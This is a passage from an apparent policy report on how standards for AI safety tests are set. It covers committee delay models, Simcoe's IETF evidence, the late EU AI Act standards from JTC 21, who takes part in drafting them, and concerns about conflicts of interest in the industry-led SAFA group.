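AI developers already have this option, since each can publish its own tests while discussing common ones. But in a market for compatible products, companies benefit from following the leader because a product that works with everyone else's is worth more. If one AI developer adopts a strict hacking test, its rivals get no such benefit from copying it and may gain customers if they don't. The case for unilateral action is therefore weaker for safety tests than for plugs or file formats.

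Farrell and Simcoe treat consensus in a committee as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side gives up. Suppose two developers each propose a hacking test. Each knows how good its own proposal is but not how good the other's is. Both would rather have either test than none, but each has built its evaluation systems around its own proposal and would have to rebuild them if it lost. They can't pay each other to give way, and no compromise is available. Each holds out as long as it expects to gain more from the chance that the other is about to concede than it would lose from further delay.

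In the model, the side that concedes receives a share *L* of the adopted proposal's quality, and the winner receives a larger share, *W*. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*. If the winner gets twice as much as the loser, *v* is 1. A side whose proposal has quality *q* gives up at time

*t*(*q*) = (*v*/*r*) × ln(*μ*/*K*(*q*)).

Here *r* is the rate at which both sides discount the future, *μ* is the average quality of proposals, and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average contributed by proposals at least as good as *q*. As *q* rises, *K*(*q*) falls and the side waits longer. A side with a stronger proposal has more to gain from winning, so it outlasts the other, and the committee chooses the better proposal after a delay. Doubling the vested interest doubles the delay without improving the choice.

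To illustrate the size of the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each proposal's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and both sides discount the future by 10% a year. The better of two proposals then has an average quality of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for one chosen by coin toss. The last column gives the quality of the adopted standard, discounted for the wait.

| How the committee decides | Average delay | Discounted quality |
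|---|---|---|
| Holding out; winner gets 10% more than the loser | About 3 months | 0.65 |
| Holding out; winner gets twice as much | About 2 years 3 months | 0.53 |
| Holding out; winner gets three times as much | About 4 years 6 months | 0.46 |
| Coin toss at the start | None | 0.50 |

When the vested interest is small, arguing wastes little time and is worthwhile. If the winner gets three times as much as the loser, the committee would do better to toss a coin on the first day. Farrell and Simcoe also consider a neutral member who knows nothing about the proposals but can end the contest. If the winner gets twice as much as the loser, this member should let the argument run for about 14 months and then choose at random. Most weak proposals have dropped out by then, so stepping in at that point raises the discounted quality from 0.53 to 0.57.

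The result depends on treating a side's patience as a sign that its proposal is good. A large company may hold out longer because it can afford to, and Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that the contest may then favour large firms' proposals. They also count only the payoffs to the two sides. In a dispute over a safety test, this leaves out the people a dangerous model could harm, so delay could harm society much more than it harms the committee.

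An ISO/IEC committee also doesn't give each member a veto. Its leaders must try to resolve sustained opposition, but they don't have to succeed, and they decide whether there is consensus. One stubborn company can therefore slow the work but not stop it. A group of national bodies can also stop it if they cast more than a quarter of the votes against it.

### What happened when the Internet became a business

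*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) tests whether commercial conflict slows committees down. Simcoe used the public archives of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that run the Internet. The IETF began as a small community of academic and government researchers. As the Internet became valuable, companies with products to protect joined, and the share of participants from the private sector rose from about 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001.

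Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Drafts that became proposed standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to last revision. For each working group, he calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on its discussion list that ended in .com or .net, with special rules for addresses outside the United States. A higher ratio meant more companies and, he assumed, more conflict over who would profit from the standard.

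Simcoe used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a control group to estimate how much longer standards took as the number of companies grew. These documents go through the same review as standards but don't receive the IETF's endorsement, so companies have little reason to argue over them. Comparing commercial and academic groups would have been misleading, since companies might be drawn to the hardest technical problems.

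Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the control group. Participation rose by about 30 points, so the typical standard took nearly eight months longer. Simcoe found a smaller effect, 5.4 days per point, when he compared documents within the same working group. He found a larger one, 12.3 days with a wide margin of error, when he corrected for the possibility that contentious drafts had moved to the unendorsed track. With these estimates, the same 30-point rise would add about five to twelve months.

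The slowdown was worst near the applications that people use, where new products were appearing quickly. Simcoe found little or no effect in the older, more settled layers of the network. Drafts with authors from universities or non-profit organisations also took three to six months longer relative to the control group. He suggests that these authors had less to trade than companies, which can give way on one standard and ask for something in return on another.

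The control group also slowed down, with its documents taking 31 days longer each year, compared with 49 days for standards. If the control group reflects ordinary delay accurately, well over half of the slowdown in standards had other causes, such as harder technology or overworked reviewers. The remaining 18 days a year add up to about six months over a decade, which fits Simcoe's main estimate.

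The study is good evidence that commercial stakes can slow a committee working on AI safety tests, but poor evidence of how large the delay would be. In the IETF, anyone can submit a draft to a working group, and the group's chair judges whether there is "rough consensus", whereas SC 42 has national delegations and formal ballots. A dispute over a test threshold could also be fiercer than one over a network protocol, because a developer that fails the test may have to hold back a product worth billions. But companies may find it easier to agree on rules for reporting a test than on a technology that one of them owns.

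Slower standards can be better. In Simcoe's model, some delay is efficient because the proposals improve, and only the delay caused by fighting over private gains is wasted. He found that slower IETF standards attracted more citations, but noted that more important standards might both take longer and attract more citations.

### Telling the causes apart

A testing standard may be late because participants have conflicting commercial interests, because they don't yet know how to measure what they want to measure, or because one of them would prefer to have no standard. These causes call for different remedies, but they can look the same from outside, as they do at first sight in JTC 21's missed deadlines.

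ISO/IEC committees also publish Technical Reports, which nobody has much reason to fight over because they contain information and no requirements. To test whether conflict delays standards, a researcher could compare how long SC 42 spends drafting reports and standards on similar subjects, much as Simcoe did at the IETF. The comparison would have to exclude balloting time, because the ballots differ between the two. If standards took longer mainly where the text affects which companies pass, conflict would be the likely cause. If reports took just as long, the cause would probably be the difficulty of the subject.

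Whether immature measurement science explains a committee's delay can be tested directly. Several evaluators with no stake in the result could run the same draft test on the same models. If their scores differed by more than chance would explain, the committee would have good reason to wait, because publishing a pass mark early would give people false confidence. If the scores agreed but the committee members still couldn't, immature science would not justify the delay. Paskov and colleagues describe a field with no generally established protocol for evaluating AI, which makes this explanation plausible for at least some of the delay.

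Farrell and Simcoe's model, in which both sides lose something every day they fail to agree, does not fit a participant that benefits from delay. Suppose a developer can sell its AI model freely while no test exists and expects to fail any test the committee is likely to adopt. It then loses nothing by waiting and never has a reason to concede. The automatic cancellation after 36 months pushes willing members to finish, but it also means this developer only has to hold out until then. The developer would need allies, because leaders can overrule a lone objector, but a few well-timed technical objections could use up months.

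It is hard to prove that a participant is delaying a standard on purpose, but a record of comments would help. A participant that wants a workable test will usually propose replacement text and drop its objection once the committee accepts the change. One that wants delay may keep raising new objections, or reject as unproven a method it already uses to test its own models before release. Neither pattern is conclusive in a single case, since an engineer may discover a real problem late. Stronger evidence would be a company's objections repeatedly coming just before its product launches, or stopping when a law or a large customer began to require a test.

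Outsiders can't easily examine the evidence on delays in ISO/IEC committees. These committees must respond to every comment they receive on a draft, and they circulate the comments to their members. The IETF's archives are open to everyone, so Simcoe could measure delay there draft by draft.

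## Why did the European AI standards miss their deadlines?

JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 it had finished work on one of the ten subjects the European Commission had asked it to cover. The task was large and unfamiliar, experienced drafters were scarce, and members disagreed over some of the most important texts. The Commission had also allowed less time for all ten subjects than ISO/IEC normally allows for a single standard. For more than half of that time, legislators were still changing the law the standards had to fit.

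### Two missed deadlines and one finished standard

The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, about 23 months later. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) is dated 14 January, but the Commission didn't adopt the new request until 23 June. The final text, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), moved the deadline to 31 August 2025.

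That left 69 days to finish the standards. The decision also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work programme, which made it due about a week before the standards themselves. Nobody involved can have expected them to meet this date. In April, Kroet (2025) had reported for Euronews that CEN-CENELEC expected the standards in 2026, and that the Commission might offer companies "alternative solutions" in the meantime. In September, JTC 21's secretariat told national governments that the new deadline was August 2026, a year later than the date in the decision. Its presentation, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), contains no explanation for the difference. In October, CEN and CENELEC set their own target of the last quarter of 2026.

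The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. The working group unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). National bodies could comment until 22 January 2026. CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC took nearly 38 months from the original request to adopt it, close to the 36 months ISO/IEC allows before its final vote.

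The other nine subjects were unfinished on 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament's research service last updated its timeline, *AI Act*. This is a count of subjects, not documents, because one document can cover several subjects and one subject can need several documents. The table compares the committee's plans, as reported in ETUC's December 2025 newsletter, with what happened next. The risk management draft sent to national bodies, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dates from May. The German consultation on it ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Slovenian editions of the logging draft (CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and the cybersecurity draft (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, 2026) are dated 1 July.

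| Subject | Plan in December 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry closes 22 January 2026 | Adopted in July, cited in October |
| Risk management | Draft ready by mid-December | Enquiry draft in May; German comments until November |
| Logging | Enquiry from 23 January | Slovenian edition of the draft in July |
| Transparency; human oversight | In the same document as logging | Unfinished in October |
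| Accuracy; robustness | Enquiry from 11 February | Unfinished in October |
| Cybersecurity | New draft by Christmas | Slovenian edition of the draft in July |
| Datasets | Working draft by early 2026 | Unfinished in October |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry by February | Unfinished in October |

JTC 21 also had other work. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on quality and standards, lists 18 published documents and 35 in development. One published standard covers the competence of professional AI ethicists, which isn't among the Commission's ten subjects. On 30 September 2025 the Technical Board, which oversees CEN and CENELEC's whole programme, stopped registering new projects unrelated to the request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry.

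### Why the drafting was slow

The Commission based its 2023 request on its own proposal for the AI Act. Parliament and the national governments then amended the proposal, and the final law didn't appear until 12 July 2024, almost 14 months into a 23-month schedule. The Commission later replaced the request and said one reason was to match the final text.

JTC 21 was also limited in how much existing work it could borrow. Under the Commission's decision, the standards shouldn't build on ISO or IEC documents unless they were compatible with the Act's definitions and aims. ETUC's September 2024 newsletter reported that the committee had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC. This gave Europeans control over the text but left them with more to write.

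The decision calls for standards that reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning practice that the field already accepts as good and is based on established findings. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, points out that some of the requested subjects have no state of the art. On those subjects, the committee had to agree on what good practice was before it could write the standards.

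The novelty of AI can't be the whole explanation, because delays also affect older industries. Smith notes that the revision of the European cement standard has gone on for more than a decade. Radio equipment makers had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessment instead of assessing their own products. Smith also blames the limited resources of the standards organisations and the size of JTC 21, one of the largest European standards committees in memory.

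The Commission and the committee's secretariat explain the staffing problem differently. At a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials said the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise, ETUC reports. The secretariat had told governments in September that many of the experts joining were new to drafting standards, and that building consensus takes time. Both may be right, since a committee can have plenty of people to comment on a draft and too few who can write one. About 200 people registered for the Copenhagen meeting, yet the group working on datasets was still asking for contributions. The Commission's explanation suggests recruiting specialists, while the secretariat's suggests training newcomers and allowing more time.

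The Commission also added work by checking drafts. In late 2025 it found that the cybersecurity draft didn't meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, so the drafters began to rewrite it. Officials said they would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. The risk management drafters finished their text in December and sent it to the Commission, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), but the enquiry version dates from May. An early check may still save time overall, since a standard that the Commission refuses to cite gives companies no presumption of conformity.

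The subject of a standard affected how quickly members agreed on it, as two drafts from the same working group show. The group agreed unanimously on the quality management draft in October 2025, but in December it was still finishing its review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the risk management draft. Both projects had the same parent committee, procedure and supervisor at the Commission, so none of these alone can explain the difference. For quality management, the group could start from an ISO/IEC counterpart, though an inadequate one, and the subject is mostly how a company organises its work. A risk management standard has to cover how a provider decides that a risk is acceptable, which gives members more to argue about, both technically and commercially.

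### The emergency measures of October 2025

Like an ISO/IEC standard, a European one normally faces two national votes: one at the enquiry stage and, once the committee has dealt with the comments, a formal vote on the final text. Between 14 and 16 October 2025, the Technical Board made two exceptions for JTC 21:

- If the enquiry vote is positive, CEN-CENELEC can publish the standard without a formal vote.
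- Small groups of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then pass them to the working groups for information and final comments.

Bertuzzi (2025) called CEN and CENELEC's decision to give the delayed drafts to hand-picked experts unprecedented, and reported strong opposition from the specialists doing the work (*European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*). Leaders of several of the projects wrote to the two organisations asking them to restore the consensus process. They argued that the decision broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025).

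In its *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. It said the working groups would still see each draft and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The committee's chair also prepared a plan to carry out the measures, which ETUC said took the experts' concerns into account.

Outsiders can still comment, but if the vote is positive and CEN-CENELEC skips the formal vote, the committee doesn't deal with their comments until the next version of the standard. A national body that supports most of a draft but has found a serious error would normally vote yes and ask for a correction. Under the new rule it has a reason to vote no, because CEN-CENELEC can skip the formal vote only after a positive result. The rule is meant to save time, but it could produce more negative votes.

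By October 2026 the measures had produced little that companies could use. The small groups weren't responsible for the text of EN 18286, since its working group had agreed on it the day the Board's meeting began. Skipping the formal vote may still save some weeks on the drafts that have reached the enquiry stage.

### How the delay changed the law

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them until standards and other support tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected that condition and set fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun.

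| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, the two main reasons for the postponement were the late standards and the late creation of national authorities to enforce the rules. The original date might therefore have slipped even if the standards had been finished on time.

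The new dates also leave little time. EN 18286 took 171 days from the end of its enquiry to adoption, and another 94 days to citation in the Official Journal. If the risk management standard moves at the same pace from the end of the German consultation, CEN-CENELEC will adopt it around the beginning of May 2027 and the Commission will cite it in early August. Providers of hiring software would then have about four months to apply it before their duties begin. The standard could easily take longer, since hundreds of points in its text have been disputed. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so it would need to be extended or replaced before then.

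### Did companies gain from a delay they had helped to cause?

Companies with high-risk systems gained 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 for regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The later starting date lets companies bring more systems to market before the duties apply, and Legal 500 notes that some may consider launching early to benefit from this.

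It is much harder to establish whether companies caused the delay. They take part in JTC 21, and some would have had a motive to slow it down. But the committee's drafts are confidential, and the public record doesn't show who filed the 400 requests on risk management or whether those requests improved the text. The European Ombudsman is investigating the transparency of the process. The official explanations contain no accusation of obstruction by companies, but the Commission and CEN-CENELEC depend on these participants and have little reason to accuse them.

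The timing also weakens the accusation. Until November 2025, the law was due to take effect on a fixed date, whether or not the standards were ready. A company that held up the committee risked having to comply in August 2026 without a standard to follow, which Smith describes as more complex and costly. Delay would have helped the company only if legislators then moved the date. A company might have bet on that, especially after reports that the Commission was considering a postponement, but JTC 21 had already reported significant delays by September 2024.

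The Commission's proposal of November 2025 gave companies a stronger motive to delay the standards, because until legislators settled on fixed dates, slower drafting could have meant later duties. The risk management standard did move slowly then, but the Commission had the draft for part of that time, so the dates alone don't show that companies were responsible.

Asking legislators for more time is also different from obstructing a committee. Before proposing the postponement, the European Commission held a public consultation, a call for evidence, a "reality check" with stakeholders and a panel of small and medium-sized companies. A company could have lobbied openly for a later date through these channels while its engineers worked hard on the standards. The record supports the claim that companies benefited from the delay, but not that they deliberately caused it.

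### What the case can say about testing frontier models

According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a provider that follows EN 18286, the quality management standard, gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. That legal effect is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggested when it announced that the standard "changes everything". EN 18286 is a management-system standard, covering matters such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. One of the unfinished standards covers the accuracy of the system itself.

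The delay did not hold up the part of the Act that applies to frontier developers, because JTC 21's programme covers only high-risk systems. Duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine those providers began a year later. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and the code of practice for them gives no presumption of conformity.

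JTC 21's record is better evidence about committees whose texts carry legal force than about danger tests. Much of its work had to satisfy the Commission as well as its members, whereas a private body such as SAFA would not have to satisfy the Commission. However, SAFA would have to measure how dangerous an AI system is, a problem the European programme largely avoids. Even the requested cybersecurity standard covers protecting an AI system from attackers, not testing whether the system can attack someone else.

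## Who takes part in writing the standards, and who is missing?

Company employees and consultants write much of JTC 21's text, alongside academics, trade unionists and consumer advocates. Only national delegations can vote. Outsiders can't tell exactly what share of JTC 21's members come from companies, because the committee doesn't publish members' names and its own membership list doesn't show their employers. SAFA's planning is narrower, involving only three developers.

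### How people get a seat

To work on JTC 21, an engineer first joins her national standards institute, usually through an employer that pays the membership fee. She can then sit on the institute's mirror committee, which decides the country's position on European drafts, and ask to join the national delegation. In JTC 21's working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers and try to agree on a text. The national institutes vote on the drafts. The head of a delegation must present the mirror committee's position, even if his employer dislikes it.

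A company with offices in several countries can join several institutes. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, quotes an expert who saw people from seven countries, all with the same manager, raise their hands and make very similar points. Joining several institutes lets a company have more people speak for it in a working group, but doesn't automatically give it more votes, since it still has to persuade each mirror committee.

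An official on one standards committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. In the French, British and Dutch committees, whose members the group could identify, industry held more than half the seats. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations.

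EU law gives a seat without a vote to four organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. They can still have influence. Small Business Standards, for example, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work.

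None of the four has an automatic right to attend ISO/IEC meetings, where some of the European text originates. Corporate Europe Observatory found that in late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC documents. Seven of those ISO/IEC documents had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies. So a consumer group that can afford to attend only the European meetings often starts from a text that companies have already shaped.

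The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that develop frontier models, so an independent evaluator or a hospital can't join. Anyone can send NIST comments on a draft, but NIST decides what to change. SAFA's three founders choose whom to approach.

### What a seat costs

Staff time is likely to be the largest cost of taking part. Suppose an organisation assigns one full-time expert to JTC 21 at €90,000 a year including overheads, pays a €5,000 membership fee, and sends her to four meetings abroad at €1,500 each. Her time would account for nearly 90% of the total. These figures are invented, but they show why waiving the fee wouldn't be enough to bring in a small charity. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part in meetings and consolidating feedback is a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit needed nine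 months just to get access to the documents.

EU grants pay part of the bill. The European Commission gives these yearly averages, which cover work on all European standards and not only those for AI:

| Organisation | Interest it represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
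| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

If each person costs €90,000, ETUC's grant would pay for four people to cover every industry. The Commission says that EU money covers most of these organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both can be right, because a grant can cover most of the cost of the work a group does without paying for all the work it wants to do.

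Academics who help write standards have less time for research and teaching. In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, White and Larsson (2025) argue that academics should take part much more, and point to precedents for recognising similar work with science-policy organisations. Their university's AI network, AI Lund, has supported membership of the Swedish committee.

Companies can also afford to host or sponsor meetings. JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the November 2024 plenary in Turin. When asked about Dublin, the Commission replied that the host country's standards institute chooses the venue, and that a university had hosted the next plenary, in Bath. This kind of support is weak evidence of influence over a standard, but a trade union would struggle to offer it.

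### Counting the experts on JTC 21

No public list of JTC 21's members existed, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on it. It added people whom others described as members, and a few from conference profiles and similar sources. By January 2025 it had found 143 people.

| Employer | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
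| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, described the 143 as the members taking part in the committee, but they were a sample. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 were members, the true share of corporations and consultancies could have been between 39% and 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some groups report their membership more readily than others. That seems optimistic,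 since consultants can win clients by advertising a role in AI standards, while civil servants gain little from it.

Counting participants by employer also doesn't show whose interests they represent. A consultant may work for Google or for a small manufacturer, and doesn't have to declare which. Two corporate employees may want opposite things. For example, a medical-device maker that buys AI models might welcome demanding tests of its suppliers. A count of participants also doesn't show who writes the standards.

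In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that most participants came from industry and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But thirteen months later it said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025.

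The membership may have changed in the meantime, but the way consultants were classified could also explain the difference. If Corporate Europe Observatory had counted all its consultants as independents, corporations would have fallen to 38% of its sample. The questionnaire's results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so the public can't check how many experts answered or how the consultants described themselves.

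In its reply, attached to the Commission's, CEN-CENELEC says it holds a public enquiry on every finished draft. It also says it has done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. But confidentiality limits what these channels can offer. The newsletter, which ETUC coordinates, refers readers who want details of a project to their national institute.

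Participants may also think the secrecy rules are stricter than they are. A member of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules prevented even discussing who was on the committee. The code of conduct, as the Commission quotes it, forbids naming participants without consent when using information that isn't in the official minutes. That wording appears to protect what people say in meetings rather than the fact that they attend.

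### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. She can't investigate CEN and CENELEC directly because they are private organisations, so the complaint was against the Commission. The group argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016, and that the Commission must therefore ensure that people can see who writes them.

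Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). She wrote to the Commission that day with a list of questions and a request to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission replied on 12 February 2026.

| What the complaint asked for | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
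| Publish the experts' affiliations | The platform shows only which national institute appointed each expert |
| Make consultants declare their clients | Conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's expert groups don't suit standards work |
| Publish minutes and working documents | Drafts aren't yet law, and publication would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests |
| Improve the balance of interests | Industry's role is central; the Commission already funds other groups and encourages public authorities to join |

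The second answer addresses only part of the demand. Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission fears that this requirement would exclude every company that sells AI systems. But a consultant could disclose her clients without losing her seat. The commercial argument is stronger for withholding drafts than for withholding names. National institutes sell the finished standards, so publishing drafts for free might reduce their sales, but publishing a list of employers would not.

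The Commission also had more access to the documents than some of its answers suggest. In August 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that its digital department didn't receive minutes directly. But JTC 21 uploads its minutes to the internal platform, where five officials in the Commission's AI Office have access to the committee's folders. Those officials could read minutes that the public couldn't, though having a login may not count as holding a document under EU law.

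On 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho acknowledged that the European Commission had clarified how it monitors the drafting of standards and tries to include more groups. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, also raised an unresolved legal question. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, but it didn't decide whether that interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho called a meeting to discuss this and whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

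In February, the Commission argued that no AI standard yet had legal effect. EN 18286 gained that effect in October, when the Commission cited it, but the public still has no official list of the people who wrote it or their employers.

European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the European Commission on 27 November to make AI standards development more transparent. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) says the Commission is responsible for ensuring that the standards organisations act, although the Commission had described their procedures as internal matters. The Ombudsman's findings don't bind the Commission, so any change depends on its willingness to press CEN and CENELEC, or on a court ruling.

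### Who belongs to the other bodies

The bodies closest to frontier testing have the narrowest membership. The table lists the Frontier Model Forum's founders and the two companies that joined in 2024. For the NIST consortium, it describes the launch in February 2024, when the consortium had more than 200 members.

| Body | AI developers | Other businesses | Members outside industry | Countries |
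|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | None | None | United States |
| MLCommons | Google and Meta, among others | Chipmakers and other technology companies | University researchers | Several, including the United States and China |
| NIST consortium | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others | Deployers such as banks and payment companies | Evaluators, universities, civil society, state and local governments | Mainly the United States |
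| SAFA working group | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | None reported | None reported | United States |

The NIST consortium has the widest range of members, but membership gives them no vote on NIST's guidance. SAFA might become broader after it opens. 李 reports that its working group has discussed Beth Barnes, founder of the non-profit evaluator METR, as a possible scientific adviser. It is unclear from the reported plan whether an adviser could overrule the founders.

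Governments have no reported seat in the SAFA group, and neither do people from countries that will use frontier models without building them. JTC 21 is much more international, but it doesn't write tests for those models.

### The businesses outside SAFA

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the large laboratories of being a "cartel" that used safety as cover. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that he disputed "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", according to The Straits Times.

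A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to raise prices, limit output or keep others out of a market. The reported SAFA plan does not involve prices. Hassabis's original proposal did allow for a coordinated slowdown, which would limit output whatever its purpose. SAFA's founders would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, before the companies that may later reach those benchmarks have a say.

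Cohere competes with the three founders, so Gomez has a commercial reason to object. SAFA's first rules might never apply to Cohere, since developers below the thresholds would be exempt. But if large customers began asking every supplier to prove that it met SAFA's standards, Cohere could lose sales unless it followed rules it had no part in writing.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, have a similar complaint. 李 reports fears in the industry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for these developers to help set the standards. They also have a practical reason to take part early, because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, while a company that runs its model on its own servers can add a safeguard after a bad test result.

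Deployers, the businesses that use other companies' models in their own products or work, are missing from both SAFA's working group and the Frontier Model Forum. They see failures that a pre-release test may miss, such as a model that behaves well in the laboratory but misuses its access to a bank's payment system. They would also suffer some of the harm caused by a weak test. But strict testing isn't always in their interest, since a business that depends on the next model may not want a long delay.

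### Could outsiders write the tests?

One defence of a small founding group is that few others have the necessary knowledge or computing power. Hassabis argued for industry funding on similar grounds. Developers do have an advantage in knowledge, since they know how they trained a model and have often spent months trying to make it misbehave. They also tend to have written material ready when a committee starts work. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a project often begins with an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it, and so set the terms for everyone else.

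But people outside the largest developers already write danger tests, such as DualChem and the International Network's guide to evaluation. SAFA's founders are considering Barnes as an adviser, so they evidently expect to find expertise outside their companies. However, some outside experts depend on developers' cooperation, and good evaluators are scarce enough that a new body would have to compete for them.

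The argument about computing power is flawed because testing a frontier model takes far less of it than training one. The hypothetical network test described earlier would take at most 8,000 hours of running the model, which at €20 an hour would cost up to €160,000 per model. A government or a medium-sized company could afford that several times a year, but ETUC's entire annual standards grant would pay for only two tests. The price could be much higher if the evaluator had to retrain the model to reveal its full abilities, but it would still be far below the cost of building the model.

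However much money or computing power an evaluator has, it needs the developer's permission to test a closed model with its safeguards off. Developers therefore have to cooperate for the test to run, but they don't need a majority of the votes on what the test requires.

Technical knowledge is also not enough to set the threshold. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to break into a hospital's network, but it is partly a judgement about acceptable risk to say how likely is too likely for the developer to release it. The hospital and its patients have as much at stake in that judgement as the developer.

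## How can a conflict of interest change what a safety test requires?

A company with a stake in a safety test can get a better result without falsifying anything. It can press for a narrower list of models or dangers, a more lenient scoring rule or a confidential report, and it can usually offer a respectable technical argument for each. American courts have found that companies misused safety standards for boilers and electrical wiring in this way. In AI, the best evidence of such influence comes from a popular ranking of chatbots. There is no comparable proof that a company has skewed a test of dangerous abilities in its own favor.

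### What counts as proof of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire their own regulation and shape it for their benefit. The state can give an industry things it can't easily get by itself, such as a barrier against new competitors. In one of his tests, Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher in states where farmers owned many trucks and lower where trucks competed closely with the railways. That pattern fits his theory, but limits were also higher in states with better roads, which would be expected even if states cared only about the public.

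Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli extended the question to private rule-makers such as ISO and the IEC in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They surveyed companies in the United States and Europe and argued that technical standards create winners and losers, as laws do. In their account, a company wins by learning of a proposal early and having a well-organised national institute represent it. European companies had this advantage over American ones, whose many standards bodies compete.

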